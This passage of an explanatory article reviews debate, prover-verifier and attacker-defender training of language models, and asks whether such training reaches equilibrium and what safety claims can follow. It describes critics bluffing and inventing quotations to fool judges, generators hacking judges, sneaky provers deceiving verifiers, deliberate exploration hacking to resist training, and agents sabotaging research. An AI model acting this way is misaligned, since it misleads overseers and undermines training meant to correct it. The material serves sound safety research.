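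Kenton and colleagues offer task difficulty as one explanation. The Qwen model had almost mastered its easier problem set before training began, and they suspect that the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text) for this reason. DeepMind's players still had much to learn about both solving and criticising. DeepMind also used more capable models and trained all of their weights.

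DeepMind's own runs suggest two simpler causes, because each produced a similar failure within a single set-up. Removing the word limit let the critic dominate. Weakening the judge, by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, led the critic to bluff and invent quotations, and the judge believed it. With the weakened judge, a rebuttal from the generator brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge. Speaking last can't be the whole explanation, since the critic also spoke last in DeepMind's successful runs.

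Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs to train at all. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published its first results on debate in 2026, studied this without changing any weights. For each question, it sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater. A weaker judge scored every debate.

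The group then simulated stronger players by best-of-n selection, which draws n options at random and keeps the one with the best score. With N options ranked from worst to best, the option of rank k is chosen with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 critiques and n = 10, the critic uses the strongest critique 18% of the time. The calculation works backwards through the debate, finding the critic's choice for each solution and then the proposer's choice given how well each solution survives. Because it computes these choices directly, it can't cycle or diverge, so it can't show whether gradient training would.

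On programming problems, selecting solutions the judge favored raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect. Strengthening the critic by selection had no measurable effect on accuracy in programming, visual puzzles or formal proofs. The study covered only 28 questions, and Arcadia Alignment concludes that it doesn't settle whether a stronger critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

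By contrast, DeepMind's preliminary runs with frozen critics did no better than training without a critic, which Kenton and colleagues take as a sign that the critic must train too. The amount of optimisation may account for the difference. A trained generator can learn a trick that fools the judge on every question, but best-of-n can't, because it works on each question separately. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems, the ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. A fixed critic might therefore be enough at first and fail once the generator has learned how to get past it. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that a stronger critic may help only after the proposer has begun to overfit to the fixed one.

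The critic also has to know something the judge doesn't. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of debater and judge on programming problems and visual puzzles, again without training. In three pairs, debate made the judge clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weighs both kinds of answer equally. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers. Debate made no difference in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising errors and, once a critic had spoken, the judge checked the solution less often and treated the criticism as testimony.

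This is a hypothesis, as Elasky and colleagues say, because it rests on only five pairs. It fits DeepMind's results with the weakened judge, which had little capacity to check the critic's claims. It also describes the players at only one moment. Training changes the critic, so a pair that passes such a test at the start may fail it later.

Earlier work measured success by the judge's accuracy instead. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers. They reported the first case in which training debaters made the judge significantly more accurate, after another researcher's 2023 attempt had failed to show this. But they assigned each debater an answer to defend, and half the time it was the wrong one. Because the debaters couldn't choose their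 answers, the experiment didn't test whether training makes them choose honest ones, which is what the argument from equilibrium is about.

Matching the rewards to a theory may not be enough either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language-model agents on prover-estimator debate, the protocol intended for the 2025 safety case sketch. They set the rewards to follow the theory's assumptions, but the paper still studies misaligned incentives.

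### Provers and verifiers trained in rounds

Kirchner and colleagues trained the verifier and the prover in turn, not simultaneously. In each round they first trained the verifier on a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. They then froze the verifier and trained a new prover against it, in both the helpful and the sneaky role. Both models were reset to their initial weights at the start of the next round, so only the collected solutions carried over.

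This is close to fictitious play on the verifier's side, since it responds to a mixture of past opponents, while the prover responds only to the latest verifier. Because each verifier restarts from the same weights, it can't forget an old trick merely because recent provers have stopped using it, as long as examples of it stay in the training mix.

It is hard to say whether the players settled, because the procedure stopped prover training early in each round, once the verifier scored the sneaky role's wrong solutions as high as the helpful role's correct ones. A round that ends this way leaves a verifier that has just been fooled, whereas at a sound equilibrium the verifier would not be fooled. Fooling the verifier did become harder over successive rounds, with the sneaky prover taking more and more training steps to reach equal scores.

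The two roles shared weights here too, which may be why the helpful prover's accuracy dipped at the end of each round. To check that sharing wasn't what slowed the sneaky role, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers against the frozen verifiers. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power could still be fooled until round 4. For verifiers with a hundredth, no attack succeeded after the initial round within 8,000 training steps. Like the frozen-opponent tests in the previous section, these attacks give only a lower bound on exploitability, since a longer or different attack might succeed.

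The pattern depended on the models' relative sizes and on the reward. With a verifier ten thousand times smaller than the prover, training became unstable. With one of equal size, the verifier didn't become more robust from round to round. A different reward, which put correctness ahead of persuasiveness, also broke the steady trend. The sneaky prover needed fewer steps in round 3 than in round 1, and the number rose only from round 5. A developer who had stopped after two rounds of the successful version could not have predicted these results. Kirchner and colleagues allow that better settings might have fixed some of these cases.

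### Attackers and defenders

Safety training can also be a game between an attacker model, which rewrites requests, and a defender model, which must answer the harmless ones and steer the harmful ones towards something safe. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2026, first released in December 2025), Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues trained both models at once with separate weights. They argue that using one network for both roles would mix up the two objectives, and that a model able to write attacks on request is unsafe to deploy as a defender.

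They made the game general-sum because in a zero-sum version the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful nor a safe reply. Instead, they reward the attacker when the defender mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, or a harmful request for a harmless one. Like DeepMind's word limits, this change is meant to remove an easy way to win.

Paulus and colleagues also claim that the game has a unique Nash equilibrium. They consider tabular policies, which set the probability of each reply to each prompt separately, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The defender's problem then splits into one problem per prompt. Each has a single best solution, which they say doesn't depend on the attacker. The attacker then has a single best response to the defender's solution.

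The step that removes the attacker from the defender's problem needs an extra assumption, such as that the rewritten prompt always reveals the original intent. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt, but its reward depends on whether the original request was harmful. If harmful and harmless requests can lead to the same prompt, the best reply depends on how often each kind does so, which the attacker controls. Paulus and colleagues exclude rewrites that change a request's meaning, but the attacker's purpose is to make the intent hard to recognise. Even if there were a unique equilibrium over tabular policies, two networks might not reach it.

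Stability depended on the training method. Versions that learned from comparisons between pairs of replies had steady learning curves. A version trained with GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, on direct scores from the judge fluctuated strongly, and the defender's results eventually declined. Paulus and colleagues say better tuning might help this version.

They also changed single parts of one successful version and measured how often attacks on the defender succeeded on two sets of test prompts:

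| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Attacker not trained to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| Judge scores each reply separately | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| No moving average of the weights | 19.9% | 49.5% |

The moving average is used in training as well as deployment. The averaged models write the prompts and replies that both players learn from, so each player faces an opponent that changes more slowly. Removing the average hurt performance the most. Training the attacker made little difference on one test but halved the success rate on the other, which again suggests that the value of a trained opponent depends on how hard the test is.

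The evidence conflicts on which type of judgement is harder to exploit. Paulus and colleagues found comparisons between two replies harder to exploit than separate scores. When Kenton and colleagues tried comparisons between two solutions in their game without a critic, the generator hacked the judge faster. The tasks and training methods differ too much to say which result would carry over to debate.

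Attacks from outside the game give some idea of how exploitable the defender was. Three existing methods succeeded on 7%, 10% and 25% of test requests against the defended Qwen model, compared with 45% to 62% against the original model. The trained attacker succeeded on 11% when it had ten attempts per request. The method that reached 25% uses unreadable text, which the game was not designed to cover. These rates are lower bounds on exploitability. Training ended after 48 hours or 1,000 steps, whichever came first, rather than when a test showed convergence.

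### Measurements and claims

None of the main experiments above computed exploitability, and most claimed nothing about equilibrium.

| Study | Reward or win rate | Accuracy | Cross-play | Exploitability | Claim about equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Rewards of both roles | Generator's accuracy; judge's correlation with the truth | Checkpoints 5% of training apart | Not measured | Learning roughly stabilised by 40% of training, without clear cycling |
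| Concurrent Qwen experiment | Judge's verdicts | Generator's and judge's accuracy | None reported | None reported | None |
| Arcadia Alignment | Proposer's win rate | Proposer's accuracy | None; no weights trained | Only the best of a few sampled critiques and rebuttals | None; a stand-in for self-play |
| Elasky and colleagues | None; no training | Judge's ability to classify answers | None | None | None; convergence left as a separate assumption |
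| Kirchner and colleagues | Verifier's scores | Accuracy of provers, verifiers and human checkers | None, though verifiers train on earlier provers' solutions | Lower bounds from new sneaky provers | Training aims for an approximate local equilibrium, without a guarantee |
| Paulus and colleagues | Rewards of both players | Attack success; general usefulness | None in the main results | Lower bounds from outside attacks | A unique Nash equilibrium for tabular policies |

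## Decide what can be claimed when equilibrium has not been shown

No experiment has shown that language models trained against each other reached a global equilibrium, but developers may still have to decide whether to use such models. They can make the weaker claim that the players are close to equilibrium on average, that their payoffs indicate success, or that no much better policy went untried in training. They can also change the game so that less depends on convergence.

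### From an average gap to an error rate

Suppose a developer has shown that a pair of debaters has an exploitability of at most 0.01, where the payoff is the chance of winning, averaged over all questions. A debater might be able to gain 0.01 on every question by changing its strategy. It might instead be able to gain 1 on one question in a hundred, where a wrong answer always wins even though the debater could have refuted it every time. Both cases are 0.01-equilibria, but in the second, debate fails completely on 1% of questions.

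The error rate can be higher still. Suppose that by changing its policy, the opponent could gain at least Δ on every question with a wrong answer, and lose nothing elsewhere. Its average gain would be at least Δ times the error rate, so with an exploitability of α,

error rate ≤ α/Δ.

If a good refutation always wins, Δ is 1 and the bound is 1%. If it raises the opponent's chance of winning by only 10 percentage points, the same exploitability allows errors on 10% of questions.

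Buhl and colleagues accept some errors in their safety case sketch because they restrict it to low-stakes settings, where a few decisions can do only a little damage. Let c be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, T the total number of decisions and ε′ the error rate at the approximate equilibrium. They suggest that the total loss, compared with an aligned system, would be of order

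ck√T + cε′T.

Dividing by T gives the average loss per decision, c(k/√T + ε′). With k = 100 and ε′ = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the first part falls from 0.1c after a million decisions to 0.01c after 100 million, while the second part stays at 0.01c. Continued training can therefore make up for changes in the agent's tasks, but it doesn't remove the errors that the approximate equilibrium allows.

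The timing of errors matters too. In the sketch, a research agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a paper, and is then reset. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible, and argue that sabotaging the research would take more bad actions than the error rate allows. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, 1% of actions are bad on average, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 in one run is below one in a million. But an agent that takes 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others has the same average error rate, and could sabotage the research in a third of its runs.

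Retraining won't prevent such a burst if it's done too late or if the debates don't expose the errors. So a low-stakes setting can tolerate a 1% error rate only if it can also tolerate the errors arriving together. Where a single bad action is enough to cause disaster, this error rate makes disaster almost certain over 1,000 actions. Buhl and colleagues say their argument doesn't cover such settings.

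### Prover-estimator debate

The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to connect equilibrium with correct answers. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, June 2025) presented the protocol. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the current proof and corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

The protocol addresses obfuscated arguments, in which a debater hides a flaw that neither side can find. For example, a debater might claim that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that the number has factors, but not what they are. The dishonest debater splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. One of these claims is false, but the opponent can't say which without finding a factor, and no fast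 way to do that is known. In ordinary recursive debate, the opponent has to pick one range to dispute and usually loses.

Prover-estimator debate gives the opponent an easier task:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and the prover earns a small reward if it matches the prover's answer.
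2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the original claim. The prover gains in proportion to the change if it named the right direction, and loses as much if it named the wrong one.
4. The prover picks a subclaim and the process repeats. After d rounds, a human judges the remaining claim directly, and the prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator was from the verdict.

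Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 30% chance of being true. The prover says this is too low and splits the claim into two parts that must both hold. If the estimator then gives each part a 90% chance, independent of the other, the whole claim has an 81% chance, and the prover gains 0.51 times that round's stake.

If an obfuscated argument has ten subclaims, the estimator can predict that exactly one is false and assign each a 10% chance of being the false one. A prover that can't locate the flaw can't exploit these probabilities.

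The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first, provability, is that some policy available to the prover correctly answers both the question and every subquestion in its argument. The second, stability, limits how much small errors on the subquestions can affect the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the answer to each subquestion is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρe.

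If a conclusion depends on 100 steps all being correct, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step could add up to certain failure. A conclusion is more stable when the evidence for it overlaps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a follow-up that proposes another protocol, studies the same notion, which it calls fractional block sensitivity.

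Both assumptions need to hold only for the honest prover's argument. If the prover knows only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol rejects them, which makes the protocol less useful but no less safe.

### How the theorem reaches 90%

The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round and reach 1 in the last, so an honest prover can recover earlier losses when the estimator's errors are exposed. The initial reward is Δ = 1/ρ^(d+1). Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on questions where the assumptions hold, an honest prover averages at least Δ whatever the estimator does. They also prove that for any prover that errs on a share γ of questions, some estimator holds the prover's average payoff to at most (1 − γ)Δ + η, where η is small.

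The theorem concerns an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which the prover leads. Allowing for a few questions where the assumptions fail, an honest prover would get at least (1 − 2ε)Δ. If each player is within α of its best payoff, then

(1 − 2ε)Δ − α ≤ (1 − γ)Δ + η + α,

which rearranges to γ ≤ 2ε + (η + 2α)/Δ. With η = εΔ and α below εΔ, the error rate γ is below 5ε. For ε = 0.02, the prover is therefore correct on more than 90% of questions.

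The permitted gap is tiny. With ρ = 2 and ten rounds, Δ is 1/2,048, so α must be below about 0.00001. At α = 0.01, the bound on the error rate is over 40, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1.

The estimator's size is also a concern. In the proof, it can be larger than the prover by a factor that grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. This is an upper bound, and a trained estimator might be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't show that it would be.

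### What the prover's payoff reveals

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a developer can tell whether training has succeeded from the prover's average payoff. This would be useful because it doesn't require knowing any correct answers. Low payoffs are informative because an honest prover with stable arguments averages at least Δ against any estimator, so a prover that averages clearly less than Δ is not playing that strategy. The honest prover can earn far more than Δ against an estimator that makes errors in the late rounds, where the stakes are highest.

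Payoffs of Δ or more are harder to interpret. Suppose the prover answers every question wrong, the estimator believes each answer with certainty, and the prover then says "about right" in every round. The prover earns the initial reward, Δ, and neither gains nor loses afterwards. An honest prover facing an accurate estimator also earns exactly Δ, so we can't tell from this payoff whether the prover is always right or always wrong.

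The estimator is what fails here. It could gain Δ by learning the correct answers, but Δ is only about 0.0005 with ρ = 2 and ten rounds. A test that measured exploitability to the nearest 0.01 would round this gain to zero.

The payoff shows success only if other evidence shows that the estimator is close to its best response. The theorem proves that a good estimator exists, but its construction doesn't help find one because it uses the true answers at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update. This is sensible when the prover leads, but the estimator still gets only as close to a best response as training can bring it.

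A developer could run the usual frozen-opponent test on the estimator by freezing the prover and training fresh estimators against it. If the prover's payoff falls, the original estimator was too weak.

Testing the prover is harder because, in a Stackelberg game, the estimator would respond to a change in the prover's policy. The developer has to retrain the estimator for each alternative prover before comparing payoffs, rather than training new provers against the frozen estimator.

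### Policies that training never tried

All these tests depend on finding better policies if they exist, but reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. If a winning reply comes up once in a million attempts and training runs 100,000 debates, the reply has only about a 10% chance of ever appearing.

A model can miss good policies unintentionally. *Failing to Explore* (2026) tested language models on interactive search tasks and found that simple search rules consistently did better. In one task, models often settled on an early local maximum and spent most of their remaining attempts near it. These tests measured behavior within a task, not learning during training, but they make it harder to assume that a capable model will search widely by default. Too little exploration also explains the earlier example from Lechner and colleagues, in which a proposer can be wrong every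 time. The proposer never loses with its first answer, so it keeps that answer and never tries the right one.

In exploration hacking, which the safety case sketch treats as the main danger, the model deliberately avoids those policies to keep training from reinforcing them. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* explains that a debater might be able to find the counterargument that exposes a false claim but choose not to use it. The false claim then wins even though the rewards are correct.

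Repeating a frozen-opponent test with new opponents may not help, because they may all miss the same weakness. Suppose each opponent has a 50% chance of missing it. If the misses are independent, five opponents will all miss it only about 3% of the time. But if the opponents come from the same base model and all avoid the argument that would expose the weakness, five tests are no better than one.

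In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist reinforcement learning by suppressing their exploration, and found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about doing this when they know enough about their training. These results show that exploration hacking is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

Buhl and colleagues call for "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that a model isn't passing up much reward. They consider this easier to pin down than ruling out scheming, because a developer can define forgone reward without deciding what a model intends. In 2025 they suggested six ways to look for such evidence, each of which leaves something uncovered:

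| Proposal | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Train another model to predict the returns to exploration | Whether much reward remains to be found | Policies unlike those the predictor has seen |
| Sample many answers from a trusted model and keep the best | A lower bound on what more exploration should achieve | Policies beyond the trusted model's ability |
| Use interpretability to explain why training levelled off | Whether equilibrium or poor exploration is the likelier cause | Mechanisms that the explanation leaves out |
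| Use singular learning theory to study how the weights respond to changes in the data | Whether some extra data would raise reward unusually fast | Changes outside the range of the analysis |
| Build models that hack exploration and try countermeasures on them | Which countermeasures work in known cases | Natural cases that differ from the artificial ones |
| Freeze one debater and keep training the other | Whether the frozen debater's reward falls | Arguments that the second debater never tries |

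Suppose a debater wins 55% of debates against a frozen opponent. If the best of 64 answers from a trusted model wins 70% against the same opponent, training has missed a possible improvement of at least 15 percentage points. If the trusted model can't beat 55%, the debater may still have better arguments available that the trusted model can't produce.

Buhl and colleagues expected that robust guarantees would need new methods that examine the model's internals. Research since then has improved exploration without guaranteeing it. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) found that seeking diverse answers beat random sampling for most combinations of model and task. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) rewards sets of answers that are accurate as a group and use different reasoning strategies. On reasoning benchmarks, this raised the chance that at least one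 of several attempts was correct.

Wider exploration also helps only if the judge is reliable. Otherwise, the search may find more ways to exploit the judge's errors, as the generator did in the DeepMind runs without a critic.

### Cooperating debaters and mistaken judges

Lechner and colleagues question whether the debaters should be opponents at all, because in the earlier example cooperating debaters make far fewer mistakes than debaters that minimise their worst-case regret.

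In that example, one special question has an unknown answer, which the judge reveals regardless of what the debaters say. The answer to every other question is "no", but only one of two arguments lets the proposer defend it safely, and knowing which argument works for one question doesn't help the proposer choose for the next. An opponent can therefore make the proposer lose half of these debates, however well the proposer plays.

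The proposer can't guarantee losing less than half the time, so it can guess at random on the special question forever without worsening its worst case. If every round asks that question, half the proposer's answers are wrong. Cooperating debaters would remember the judge's first verdict and make at most one mistake.

The example shows that minimising worst-case regret doesn't ensure learning, but it doesn't show that opposed debaters can't learn. An opposed proposer can still remember the verdict, and ordinary reinforcement learning would reward it for doing so.

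Cooperation also needs a reward. Lechner and colleagues assume that cooperating debaters share the aim of making few mistakes, but a developer who can't recognise mistakes can't directly reward avoiding them. If both models were rewarded whenever the judge accepted an answer, neither would have an incentive to point out errors. Cooperation therefore replaces the assumption that training reaches equilibrium with the assumption that both models already aim to avoid mistakes.

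The results on judging errors apply even to cooperating debaters. Let d be the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case when the judge is perfect. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, then in some games every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to kd. Some randomised learner makes at most 16kd mistakes on average, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

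This is because one wrong verdict can hide the only useful evidence. Suppose the answer to a question is "yes" only if one of 40 arguments proves it. Each debate can test two arguments, so a perfect judge settles the question in 20 debates, with 10 wrong answers if the debaters alternate between "yes" and "no". If the judge instead overlooks the decisive argument the first five times it appears, the debaters have to try every argument six times to be sure. That takes 120 debates and produces about 60 wrong answers. The proof shows that no strategy can keep the average much below 50. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, five wrong labels would add far fewer mistakes.

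The judge's errors in this example come at the worst possible moments. In another example, the errors are random in timing but always favour the wrong answer. When a third of the verdicts are wrong in this way, the right and wrong answers look equally likely, and half the debaters' answers are wrong on average. These results support Buhl and colleagues' view that systematic errors by the judge are more dangerous than random ones. They also mean that a developer can't assume a judge with a 1% error rate will produce debaters with a 1% error rate.

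### Is convergence an engineering problem?

Some of these gaps may close as training methods improve. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that developers can train debaters with standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria. On this view, convergence is mainly an engineering problem. Games research gives this view some support. Regularised self-play produced a Stratego program that beat the strongest human player, and tuned policy gradients outperformed methods with better theoretical support. People have also trained useful networks despite worst-case hardness theorems.

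Theory is also moving closer to practical methods. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, study a game in which one policy tries to reduce disagreement among preference models and another tries to increase it. Their method trains the two policies at different speeds, and they prove that its last iterate converges for tabular policies. They also give a policy-gradient version for neural networks, but the proof does not cover it.

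Someone who holds the engineering view could reasonably accept as evidence flat learning curves, cross-play without cycles, similar results from several runs, and well-funded attackers that fail to beat the final policy. They would also want high accuracy on difficult questions with known answers. If all of these results held as models grew, they would treat any undiscovered weakness as an ordinary risk to monitor and repair.

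The opposing view is that an assurance should not rest on an equilibrium that nobody can verify. KataGo looked unbeatable until someone trained an opponent that could beat it, and repairs left other weaknesses. Lechner and colleagues note that in debate, a winning strategy can exist without training ever finding it. However many attacks fail, they do not establish an upper limit on exploitability.

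Someone who holds this view would want a proven upper bound on exploitability, small enough to give a useful error rate, or a theorem linking the actual training method to such a bound. Without either, they would accept a safety argument that still works if the debaters are far from equilibrium. That argument might rely on independent checks that catch serious errors before anyone acts on them, or on the system having too little access to do irreversible harm.

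Much of the disagreement is about what happens after a missed failure. Developers can retrain a Go program that loses to a strange attack, but an AI research agent might have sabotaged work that its developers already rely on. The engineering evidence is therefore more persuasive when people can find and undo a system's mistakes.

A useful experiment for both sides would be to plant known weaknesses in debaters and count how many the testers find without being told where to look. If they found only 12 out of 20, then finding no weaknesses in the real system would be little evidence that it has none. Finding all 20 would make the tests more credible, although natural weaknesses could still be harder to find than planted ones.
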